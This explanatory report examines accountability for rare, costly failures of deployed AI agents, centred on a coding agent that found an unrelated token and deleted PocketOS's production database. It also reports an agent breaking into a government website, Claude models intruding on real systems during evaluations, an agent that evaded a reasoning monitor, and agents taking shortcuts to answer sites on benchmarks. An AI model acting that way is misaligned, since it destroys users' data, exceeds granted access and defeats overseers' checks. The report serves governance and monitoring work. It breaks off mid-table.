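# Accountability for rare, high-cost failures of deployed AI agents

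## What accountability means when an AI agent fails

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or moving money, over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and look after servers, and nearly everything these agents do is harmless. Very occasionally, one destroys a database or breaks into a computer system that nobody told it to access. Somebody then has to explain what happened, somebody has to bear the loss, and people argue about blame. Scholars of government, moral philosophers and lawyers worked out most of the ideas for settling such arguments long before AI agents existed.

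### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small American company, makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor that Information Age says is made by Anysphere. It was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS stored its data with the cloud provider Railway.

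Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described what happened in a post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password between programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production storage. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the volume and the backups Railway kept on it were gone.

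On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of them. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Reports conflict on how much of the data was recovered. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, mentions "significant data loss", and Techzine reported that nobody could fully recover the last few months. Both match what Crane wrote on the Saturday, before the recovery. He posted again on the Sunday, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes him saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding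 out. Cooper gave ABC News the same account. A Railway engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was back with all its data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says more cautiously that the data was restored "apparently in full".

Despite their other disputes that week, the customer and the supplier agree on this point. PocketOS probably lost little or no data permanently, but it lost more than 30 hours of service and a weekend of work. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion, so most of the outage seems to have been spent waiting for the right person to act.

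### Who had decided what

A driver with a missing booking could reasonably have asked any of five parties for an explanation. Each had made choices before 24 April that helped cause the deletion.

- The founder put the agent to work. Crane's company picked a top-tier model, wrote safety rules for the project, left the domain token in a file and relied on Railway's volume backups for its recent data. He has accepted part of this. "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer," he said in a reply that PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes.
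- The agent's user gave it the staging job and never asked for a deletion. Nothing in the setup forced the agent to stop for approval before a destructive command. The user may well have been Crane himself: in ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* he shares his own screen and goes through the session log. At a larger company it would probably have been an employee who had never heard of the token.
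- Anysphere wrote Cursor's standing instructions, which included a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. A rule of this sort is text that the model reads. It does not block anything. Crane complains that Cursor's marketing promised guardrails able to stop such commands, and that a Cursor team member had admitted in December 2025 to a critical bug in the mode that is supposed to hold the agent back until a person approves.
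- Anthropic trained the model and released it. In its system card for Opus 4.6, the document that accompanies a release, Anthropic reported an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated computers, at a level that did not affect its decision to deploy. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a more specific warning from the company, about "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal pilot use. That is uncomfortably close to what happened at PocketOS.
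- Railway had built two doors to the same action. A customer who deleted a volume from the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, whereas a program that sent the command through the API got an immediate deletion. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

Crane and Railway still disagree about whether customers could limit what a token could do. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to do so. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens did exist, but the process for creating a token did not make that choice obvious, and the easiest path gave customers more access than they needed. Either way, a person who wanted a token for the web domains got one that gave access to everything. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

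These parties occupy standard positions in the AI supply chain. The developer, here Anthropic, trains and supplies the model. The deployer, here PocketOS, puts an agent to work in its own operations or products. Anysphere is the toolmaker that turns the model into an agent, and Railway is the infrastructure provider on whose systems the agent acts. These labels are not fixed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists both PocketOS and Crane personally as deployers. It lists Cursor as the developer, although Anthropic trained the model, and includes the car rental businesses among those harmed. One organisation can also hold several positions, as when a model developer runs its own agents on its own servers. The rental businesses and their drivers held none of these positions and had made no decisions about AI.

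### Rare, high-cost failures

This report covers AI agent failures that are rarer, more severe and harder to reverse than everyday software failures, most of which need no theory of accountability.

Frequency means the chance of failure on any one consequential action. It has to be low enough that a careful user can run an agent for months without encountering the problem, so averages and small samples tend to miss it. Severity is the size of the loss, best judged against what the task was worth and what the victim can absorb. Clearing up a credential in a staging environment saves a developer a few minutes, but PocketOS stood to lose three months of its customers' reservations. That loss could have put it out of business, since it is a small company whose clients are also small companies.

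Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the action, and how soon. It depends as much on the systems around the agent as on the agent itself. At Railway, the same deletion was easy to undo through one interface and looked permanent through the other. PocketOS was rescued by off-site copies that Railway keeps in case of fires and hardware failures. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a worse outcome for another user, whose Claude Code agent, Anthropic's own coding tool, completed ten of eleven jobs properly but on the last one deleted about 48,000 live files, beyond recovery, in just over 100 seconds. The story relies on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is weak evidence. Still, the two outcomes differed because only PocketOS's data had a spare copy somewhere the agent could not reach.

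A rare, high-cost failure is one that is very unlikely on each occasion, does damage far out of proportion to the task, and is hard to repair before much of the harm is done. The PocketOS failure meets the last condition even though the data was recovered, because the recovery came on Sunday, after the drivers had arrived on Saturday.

### Four ways to answer for a failure

"Who is accountable?" can mean at least four things, and a good deal of the public argument over PocketOS ran them together.

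Accountability in the strict sense is a relationship between an actor and a forum. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used account of it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens's forums include parliaments, courts, auditors and professional bodies, as well as looser ones such as the press and the public. An organisation that publishes a frank account of its mistakes has met only the first of these conditions. Its openness is admirable, but it isn't accountable if nobody can question it or impose any consequences on it.

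On this test, Crane was fully accountable to his clients, who could call him all weekend and could leave. Railway was accountable to Crane, but more weakly, because he was a paying customer who had contacted lawyers and whose post drew millions of readers. It is harder to find a forum that Anysphere or Anthropic had to face. Reporters asked both companies for comment but could not compel them to answer.

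A later case had a stronger forum, a parliament, which can demand evidence and change the law. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* recounts that on 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research public spending on healthcare ran into blocks and broke into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The government criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to notify it, and a parliamentary inquiry followed.

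When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, and much of the press called this a confession. The answer doesn't make the agent accountable, because no forum can impose a consequence that matters to a coding agent. It is also unreliable as evidence, since the model wrote it after the event, in response to an angry question, and it may not describe the process that led to the deletion. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, told Live Science that oversight has to rest on records the agent cannot alter, and never on its own reports.

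Moral responsibility means deserving blame or credit for what happened. Most philosophers think it requires that the person knew, or should have known, what was likely to happen and had some control over it. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise answer for it. It comes from contracts, statutes and court decisions, and some of those rules apply even when no one is to blame. Operational ownership means having the job of managing a risk, with the authority to accept, reduce or refuse it.

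A person can bear liability, blame, accountability or ownership of a risk without bearing the others. An employer that did everything right may still have to pay for an employee's negligence, which is liability without blame. A developer who quietly skips a safety check may deserve the blame but pay nothing, because the employer pays. A new chief executive who appears before an inquiry is accountable for a predecessor's decisions. A platform engineer may own the risk of accidental deletion, handle it sensibly within the budget, and not be to blame when a deletion happens. When commenters told Crane that the loss was his own fault, they were talking about blame. His clients mostly wanted their bookings back, so they needed whoever at Railway could order a restore.

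### Why it is hard to find the responsible person

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described one obstacle to accountability, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is difficult, even in principle, to say which of them is responsible for the result.

PocketOS is a small example of this. The command would have been stopped if Crane had kept the token somewhere else, if Railway had limited the token to domains, or if Cursor had held the command until a person approved it. Each party can therefore truthfully say that the loss also required someone else's mistake, and two of them did. Cooper attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, in a statement to ABC News that Leib quotes. When people said Crane had given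 the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age.

Thompson thought we should judge people individually, by what each contributed and whether each had an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. Ignorance excuses only those who could not reasonably have known better. He rejected blaming whoever is in charge, because that person may have had no part in the matter. He also rejected blaming the group as a whole, because in practice that lets everyone in it escape blame.

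Crane pleads ignorance on two points. He says he did not know that a token for domains could delete storage, and Railway's own engineer largely supports him on this. He also says that the warning "wiping a volume deletes all backups" was buried in Railway's documentation. This excuse is weaker, because a founder whose clients cannot trade without their data might have been expected to look. Railway's position is no better. It had already built a 48-hour delay into its dashboard, so it had plainly thought about customers who delete things by accident, but it had left the older route unchanged.

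In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the possibility that sometimes nobody is to blame, which is a different problem from dividing blame among many hands. His argument starts from the two conditions above, knowledge and control. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets both conditions. If the machine does harm, we hold the manufacturer responsible when the operator followed the manual, and the operator responsible when they ignored it. But a machine that learns bases its behaviour on data and experience instead of rules that a programmer wrote, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a new situation. One of Matthias's examples is a lift controller that keeps learning from the traffic it carries and one day leaves an executive stranded, which harms her business. Nobody programmed this behaviour or could have foreseen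 it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

His argument still applies to today's agents, even though a model like Opus 4.6, unlike the machines he had in mind, does not usually keep training while it works. No one at Anthropic wrote code telling the model to search for tokens, and no one at PocketOS could have predicted the command. The Medicare break-in is an even clearer example, because the agent's task was desk research.

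The main reply to Matthias is that people remain responsible for choosing to deploy the machine. Somebody decided to connect it to live systems and what access to give it. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. Degioanni makes a similar point as an engineer when he says that "autonomy always begins with something a human hands it". A legal commentary on PocketOS published by Mondaq identifies four failures (an over-powerful token, no confirmation step, backups stored beside the original, and no human approval), and a person or a company had chosen or tolerated each of them.

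Blaming those people probably doesn't require that they foresaw the particular command, and Matthias is right that nobody could have. We blame a man who lends his car to a drunken friend, even though he can't say what the friend will hit, because he knew the kind of thing that happens. The kind of thing that happened at PocketOS was public knowledge. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Since then, Live Science has reported that agents tested by Britain's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, and that some of the agents had been facing tasks whose intended goal was out of reach because of a setup error. Anyone who deploys an agent now should expect it to improvise when it meets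 an obstacle.

This reply has a limit, because responsibility for taking a risk is not the same as blame for how it turns out. A deployer could be far more careful than PocketOS, restricting every token, keeping backups with a second provider and requiring a person to approve each deletion, and still lose its data in a way nobody had foreseen. It would be responsible for choosing to deploy the agent, but it is hard to say what it did wrong. Its customers could still demand an explanation, and perhaps money, because a deployer can be accountable or liable without being at fault. So part of Matthias's gap remains, but it is only a gap in blame.

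People tend to fill a gap of this kind by blaming whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The person protects the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) includes the case of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who mostly monitored automation had to fly by hand on unreliable readings. They made serious errors, and many accounts of the crash attributed it to those errors alone. Elish objected that these accounts left out the design of the system, which gave pilots little practice at flying by hand and then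 made them take over when flying was especially difficult.

Crane does not fit the description very well, because he had real control over where the token and his backups were stored. It would fit a junior developer at a larger company who was ordered to use the agent, with permissions that another team set and a token that a colleague left in a file two years ago. The deletion would take nine seconds, which is too short to notice, let alone stop. The inquiry would still start with the developer, because the session is in their name.

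## Why averages and samples miss rare failures

Companies usually judge an agent by totals and averages, such as tasks completed, error rates and money saved. They may also have someone read a small sample of its transcripts, the step-by-step records of what it did. This approach, called aggregate monitoring, works well for ordinary mistakes but badly for tail risk, the risk of rare, high-cost failures like the one at PocketOS. Agents seem to carry a lot of tail risk. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most of their failures are benign and some are catastrophic.

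### A one-in-a-million agent

Suppose a company's agent does 100,000 tasks a month and saves $3 on each. On any one task, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something that costs the company $5 million. These figures are invented but plausible for an agent with access to a production database.

The company first pilots the agent on 20,000 tasks. The chance of completing one task without a disaster is 0.999999, so the chance of completing all 20,000 without one is 0.999999^20,000, or about 98%. In that case the pilot ends with no losses and a gain of $60,000, and most managers who saw that result would approve the agent.

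They would be making a mistake, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million costs an average of $5 per task, which is more than the $3 the agent saves. The true average is a loss of $2 per task, or $200,000 a month. The pilot's average was calculated correctly, but the $5 million loss hadn't happened yet, so the average left out the one outcome that decides whether the agent is worth having.

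The agent does 1.2 million tasks a year, so the company should expect an average of 1.2 disasters a year. The chance of at least one in a year is about 70%.

| Disasters in the year | Chance | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | $3.6 million gain |
| One | 36% | $1.4 million loss |
| Two | 22% | $6.4 million loss |
| Three or more | 12% | $11.4 million loss, or worse |

The monthly reports look much better than this. About nine months in ten have no disaster, and each of those months shows a gain of $300,000.

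### What a clean record can prove

How much should a clean pilot reassure anyone? Statisticians have a quick way to work this out, called the rule of three. Let p be the unknown chance of failure on each task, and suppose the company has run n tasks without a failure. The chance of a record that clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a clean record would be very surprising, so we look for the value of p at which its chance falls to 5%:

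(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. The company can rule out any failure rate above 3/n with 95% confidence.

The rule is standard in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety staff use it, under regulatory requirements, to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial.

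For the 20,000-task pilot, 3/n is 1 in 6,667. At that rate, disasters would cost an average of $750 per task, so the pilot can't distinguish an agent that makes $3 a task from one that loses nearly $750. To support a claim of one in a million, the company would need 3 million clean tasks, which would take two and a half years at full volume. That still wouldn't justify using the agent, which breaks even only if the rate is below about 1 in 1.67 million. Showing that takes 5 million clean tasks. An agent whose true rate is one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million tasks without a disaster, so the company would probably suffer one before it had enough clean tasks to support the claim.

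The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate. Here the limit is 150 times the true rate, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns of the same effect with side effects that nobody observed. A clean pilot provides very little evidence either way about events this rare, so it is no reason to think that the agent is dangerous.

Reading a sample of transcripts is a good way to find common mistakes, but it will probably miss a rare disaster. Suppose reviewers read 1% of transcripts, or 1,000 a month. A mistake that the agent makes once in every hundred tasks will appear in that sample about ten times a month. Any particular disaster has only a 1% chance of being sampled. If disasters happen about once in a million tasks, the chance that a year's sample includes one is about 1.2%.

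A company would notice a $5 million loss without sampling transcripts, so it wants the sample to provide a warning beforehand. Suppose a warning sign appears in one task in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the disaster, and the agent handles 100,000 tasks a month. Reviewers who read 1% of the transcripts would still see the sign in only about one month in ten.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

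This calculation assumes that tasks fail independently, that each task is equally likely to fail, and that someone notices every failure. None of these assumptions holds for real agents, and the departures mostly make a clean record weaker evidence that failures are rare.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that agents built on the same base model can fail at the same moment on the same inputs, so a second copy that checks the first may provide little protection. Correlated failures can also make a clean record less reassuring. Suppose disasters come in clusters of ten because an unusual change to the company's systems makes ten copies of the agent fail on the same day. If the average cost stays at $5 per task, clusters must be a tenth as common as single disasters were. The chance of any disaster in a year then falls from 70% to 11%, but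 each cluster costs $50 million. On average, the company would wait more than eight years for the first cluster, and it would have an excellent record for most of that time.

A company that uses models from two suppliers shouldn't assume that it has halved its risk, because evidence suggests that different suppliers' models tend to make the same errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would explain. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. Some of that correlation would appear among any competent forecasters, since an event that surprises one usually surprises the others. In the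 simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. None of this work measured agents that delete data or move money in live systems, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

A pilot measures the failure rate only for the tasks, tools and model the company used in it, and these conditions also change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The model is also unlikely to stay the same for the 30 months our company would need to collect 3 million clean tasks. The supplier would probably release several new models in that time, and strictly speaking, the count starts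 again with each one.

Some failures are recorded as successes. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports an example from its own tests on GAIA, a set of tasks that require agents to browse the web. In many cases, the agent went straight to a site that hosted the answers. A scoring program that only compares answers would mark such a run as correct.

Poor detection weakens the rule of three. If the company notices only one failure in ten, the upper limit becomes 30/n, and the 20,000-task pilot rules out only rates above 1 in 667. A company would notice a vanished database but could easily overlook leaked customer records or a long series of wrong refunds. When a trial report lists no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied,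 and for how long. The same questions apply to a report that an agent has had no serious incidents.

### Expected shortfall

Banks have struggled with a similar problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they mostly measured their trading risk with value-at-risk. At a 97.5% confidence level, this is the loss they should exceed only 2.5% of the time. It marks where the worst losses begin but doesn't measure how large they get. The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework* (2019) explains why the committee, which sets international banking standards, replaced it with expected shortfall, the average of all losses beyond that point.

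If 1,000 companies each ran the 20,000-task pilot, about 980 would gain $60,000 and about 20 would have a disaster and lose $4.94 million overall. The worst 2.5% of results would then come from 25 companies, 20 with a disaster and five with a gain. The least bad of these 25 results is a $60,000 gain, so value-at-risk at the 97.5% level shows no loss. Expected shortfall is the average of all 25, a loss of about $3.9 million. The BIS, the Basel-based institution that publishes the committee's rules, requires banks that use their own models to calculate expected shortfall every day at the same 97.5% level.

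Expected shortfall is hard to apply to an agent because somebody has to supply the probabilities. If the company calculated it from its own pilot log, in which nothing went wrong, the result would be a comfortable gain. The measure only helps once somebody includes the $5 million loss and assigns it a probability. They could use the limit from the rule of three, which is very pessimistic, or try to estimate the rate.

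### Estimating failures that have not happened yet

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict rare failures from tests in which none occurred. Most tests ask a model each question once and record whether the answer was acceptable. This method instead estimates the probability that each question will produce a bad answer. For example, if a model gives a dangerous answer to a question twice in a thousand attempts, the estimated probability is 0.2%, although a single attempt would almost certainly look safe.

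They then looked only at the worst questions. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of questions it takes to find one that bad. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, predicts that these points will often lie close to a straight line. A test of 1,000 questions shows how risk grows between the worst 1% and the worst 0.1%, and extending the line predicts how bad the worst question in 100,000 will be.

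To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made predictions from 100 to 1,000 questions and compared them with results on up to 90,000. The predicted risk of the worst question was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of the worst ones. This is probably the most useful result for anyone who relies on averages, because extrapolating from typical behaviour mostly underestimated the risk.

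The method also did well at predicting when a model would choose power-seeking answers, but that test used multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how an agent behaves when it has real tools. Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation, and they assumed that the questions in deployment would be of the same kind as those in the evaluation. A thousandfold is plenty for our company, since a forecast from its pilot would then cover 20 million tasks. But the company would have to run many of its tasks repeatedly, in a copy of its systems where failures do no real damage, to find out how often each one goes wrong.

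Angell and colleagues made this repetition more efficient. They first showed how misleading a single attempt can be by giving 313 harmful requests to five small open models, all with safety training. With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate with one response per request, but a lower rate, 64%, with 10,000.

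Sampling 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model is a hundred times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one hundredth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and it can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

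Neither study tested an agent doing ordinary work on live systems. This kind of importance sampling also requires access to the model's internals, which a deployer who rents a closed model doesn't have. If these methods become good enough to predict agent failures, the developer will often be the only party able to use them, which would make it harder for the developer to claim that it could not have known.

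### What the Princeton reliability tests measure

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took an approach from safety engineering. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 165 general research tasks in GAIA and on 26 customer service tasks in which the agent could issue refunds and change bookings. Each model did each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail on purpose. Their twelve measures covered consistency, robustness, predictability (whether an agent's confidence matches its results) and safety.

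Accuracy rose steadily across 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. Agents that could do a task often did not succeed on every attempt. The newest models broke the rules of the customer service tasks less often than older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, and severe violations were rare.

Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average. They argue that deployers should instead treat any decline in safety as a hard limit. This is right, but their safety score is itself an average. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, and subtracts the result from 1. The agent in second place on the Princeton tracker had violations in 6% of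 tasks, with an average severity of about half the maximum, and its safety score is 0.97. The severity scale also runs from 0.25 for a low-severity violation to only 1 for a high one, so a ruinous mistake counts the same as four small ones.

The tests are also far too small to detect a one-in-a-million failure. Five attempts at 26 tasks make 130 runs, and by the rule of three, 130 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 43. Rabanser and colleagues mention that American aviation aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming that rate by observation alone would take 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Tests like the Princeton ones can help reject an agent that fails often, but they can't show that an agent is safe enough to leave alone with something irreplaceable.

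### Choosing what to review

A company that can't measure how often disasters happen can still monitor more closely where they are likely. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes that monitoring should depend on how much is at stake, whether anyone can reverse the action, and how much freedom the agent has to choose its tools. Deleting data or sending money has higher stakes and is harder to reverse than drafting a summary.

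Suppose that 1% of our agent's tasks involve deleting data or making a payment. Reviewers who read 1,000 transcripts a month could read all of these instead of a random 1% of everything. If every possible $5 million loss comes from such an action, their chance of reading the transcript that records the loss rises from 1% to 100%, for the same amount of work. They should choose transcripts by what the agent did rather than how the job was described, because the PocketOS job was a routine fix in a staging environment and nobody would have marked it as dangerous. Reading a transcript afterwards can't bring back deleted data, so some companies require a person to approve such actions first.

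The Partnership argues by analogy with other safety-critical industries, and it acknowledges that badly tuned monitoring can overwhelm its users or miss critical failures. The case for reviewing by severity rests mostly on logic so far, but it seems strong because such review takes no more resources than random sampling.

Reviewers can also count near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. For an agent, these might include a deletion that a permission check blocked, or a password that the agent found but never used. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, cites a proposal that the safety researcher Heinrich made more than 60 years earlier, that there are 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury.

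If that ratio held for our agent, near misses would occur about once in every 3,333 tasks. The pilot would contain about six, and the chance of seeing at least one would be over 99%, compared with a 2% chance of seeing the disaster itself. But nobody knows the ratio for AI agents, and according to the guidelines, Heinrich's figure was only an estimate, though people call it a law. Near misses also have to share causes with the disasters. Otherwise, a company could eliminate hundreds of near misses without making a disaster less likely.

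Counting rare failures helps only if someone acts on the count. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes how OpenAI's monitoring detected a warning sign in June 2026, but the company let the test continue.

### Anthropic's review and the incident it missed

All of these methods depend on having the right records. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its own records for cases in which a Claude model had broken into real systems during a cybersecurity test. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs and each involving a different organisation. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

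A 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic's review was far more thorough, but it still missed an incident. The company had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search left out a set of them. Staff found the set in August while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

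Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is good evidence about incidents that leave such signs, but weaker evidence about other kinds of harm, because Claude did not review the other 98% of the transcripts.

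Even a review that includes the right transcript can classify it as harmless. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the original three incidents. One type, which reads the model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the most worrying one because the model had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were simulated.

Raftari writes that "an audit is only as credible as its coverage", and that a clean result is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its records are complete and its search sensitive enough. The same limit applies to the rule of three, because n can include only the runs that somebody checked. The 141,006 runs in the first review could not support any conclusion about the set that the search had left out.

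Coverage also affects how alarming the result sounds. Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. After the wider search, the total is seven runs out of 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. Both rates are correct, but the second includes many transcripts from work in which a break-in was unlikely. A manager who wanted to look safe would quote the second rate, so anyone who receives such a figure should ask which transcripts were counted in the denominator.

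### What averages reward

Two managers might each run a copy of our one-in-a-million agent. The first runs it unchanged, and the second spends $1 per task on safeguards that make the disaster ten times less likely. After accounting for the risk of disaster, the first manager's agent loses $2 per task and the second's makes $1.50. Over a year, the first agent costs the company $2.4 million on average, while the second makes it $1.8 million.

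Their monthly reports usually make the first manager look better. In a month without a disaster, the first manager reports a gain of $300,000 and the second reports $200,000. After six months, there is a 55% chance that the first manager has had no disaster. If the company awards bonuses on savings at that point, it will more often than not pay more to the manager who is losing it money. That manager can get the larger bonus without hiding anything, simply by not asking about the risk, and may never learn of it if they change jobs after six months.

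Punishing whoever was in charge after a disaster is not much better. The careful manager still has an 11% chance of a disaster within the year and might well lose their job over it, while the careless one collects a bonus if nothing has gone wrong. The same gap between taking a risk and being to blame for the result remained in Matthias's argument.

A company could instead judge both managers on things they control. It could ask what they estimated as the worst plausible loss, how they arrived at its probability, which transcripts they reviewed, and what they did about near misses. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) recommends something similar for automated operations in general, which is to give an AI system more autonomy only when each safety requirement has a measurable signal, a response agreed in advance, and a named person to whom problems go. The first manager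 would have very little to show on these points, and the company could see this during the pilot, before losing any money.

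## Naming an owner inside the organisation

A named person, the risk owner, should have operational ownership of a risk. It is easy to appoint one without giving them the authority to switch the agent off or remove its permissions, but an employee who can only report that an agent is dangerous can't control the risk. The risk owner may not be the agent's user. At PocketOS, Crane may have been both, but in a company with hundreds of developers, the user is whoever started the session that day.

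### How a company assigns ownership

The company first needs an inventory of its agents that lists each one's job, model, tools and everything it can reach. Crane's agent deleted his database with a token he had never given it, so a list of the access he had granted would have looked harmless. Somebody also has to look for passwords and tokens that other people left on the machines an agent can read.

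The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends issuing all agent identities from one central system, so that the company can find and remove agents it no longer needs. It also recommends tying each identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. That may be enough for keeping track of agents, but a risk owner has to be a person, because another agent can't be held accountable and a department can be held accountable only through someone who works there.

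Next, the company lists the worst credible outcomes for each agent. An outcome is credible if someone can describe a chain of ordinary events that would lead to it. For an agent with access to a production database, the list might include losing the data and its backups, leaking customer records and paying the wrong people. The list should contain outcomes rather than actions, because nobody can list every action an agent might improvise.

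Each outcome then gets a risk owner. The owner should normally be the manager whose operation benefits from the agent, since that manager can change how the agent works or do without it. One agent can have several risk owners. For example, the head of finance might own the risk of wrong payments, and the head of infrastructure the risk of lost data.

The company also limits what each owner may accept alone, and it should base that limit on the worst credible loss, because averages are misleading here too. A disaster with our one-in-a-million agent would still lose $5 million, even though the safeguards from the last section leave an average disaster cost of 50 cents per task, which sounds small enough for a team leader to approve. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, sorts agents into five levels by how freely they can act. Agents at the lowest level get a light review, and those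 at higher levels go to the company's enterprise architects. This is sensible, but a tightly restricted agent can still do enormous damage if deletion is one of its few permitted actions, so a company needs a limit on losses as well.

The owner of an agent needs money, staff time and information to do the job. The information includes transcripts and reports of near misses. The owner also needs advance notice of changes, such as new permissions, to have a chance to refuse them before an incident.

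Finally, the company reviews who owns an agent's risks whenever the agent or the owner changes. A yearly review is too slow, because an agent's model, tools and permissions may all change within a month. This means that nobody can grant an agent a new permission without the risk owner's agreement, and that the paperwork for a departing employee lists the risks they own.

### A sample ownership record

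If the company pays the extra $1 per task for the safeguards, its record for the $5 million disaster might look like this example, in which the people and spending limits are invented.

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Agent | Billing agent, 100,000 tasks a month |
| Reach | Production database, payment system, and any credential on the servers it can read |
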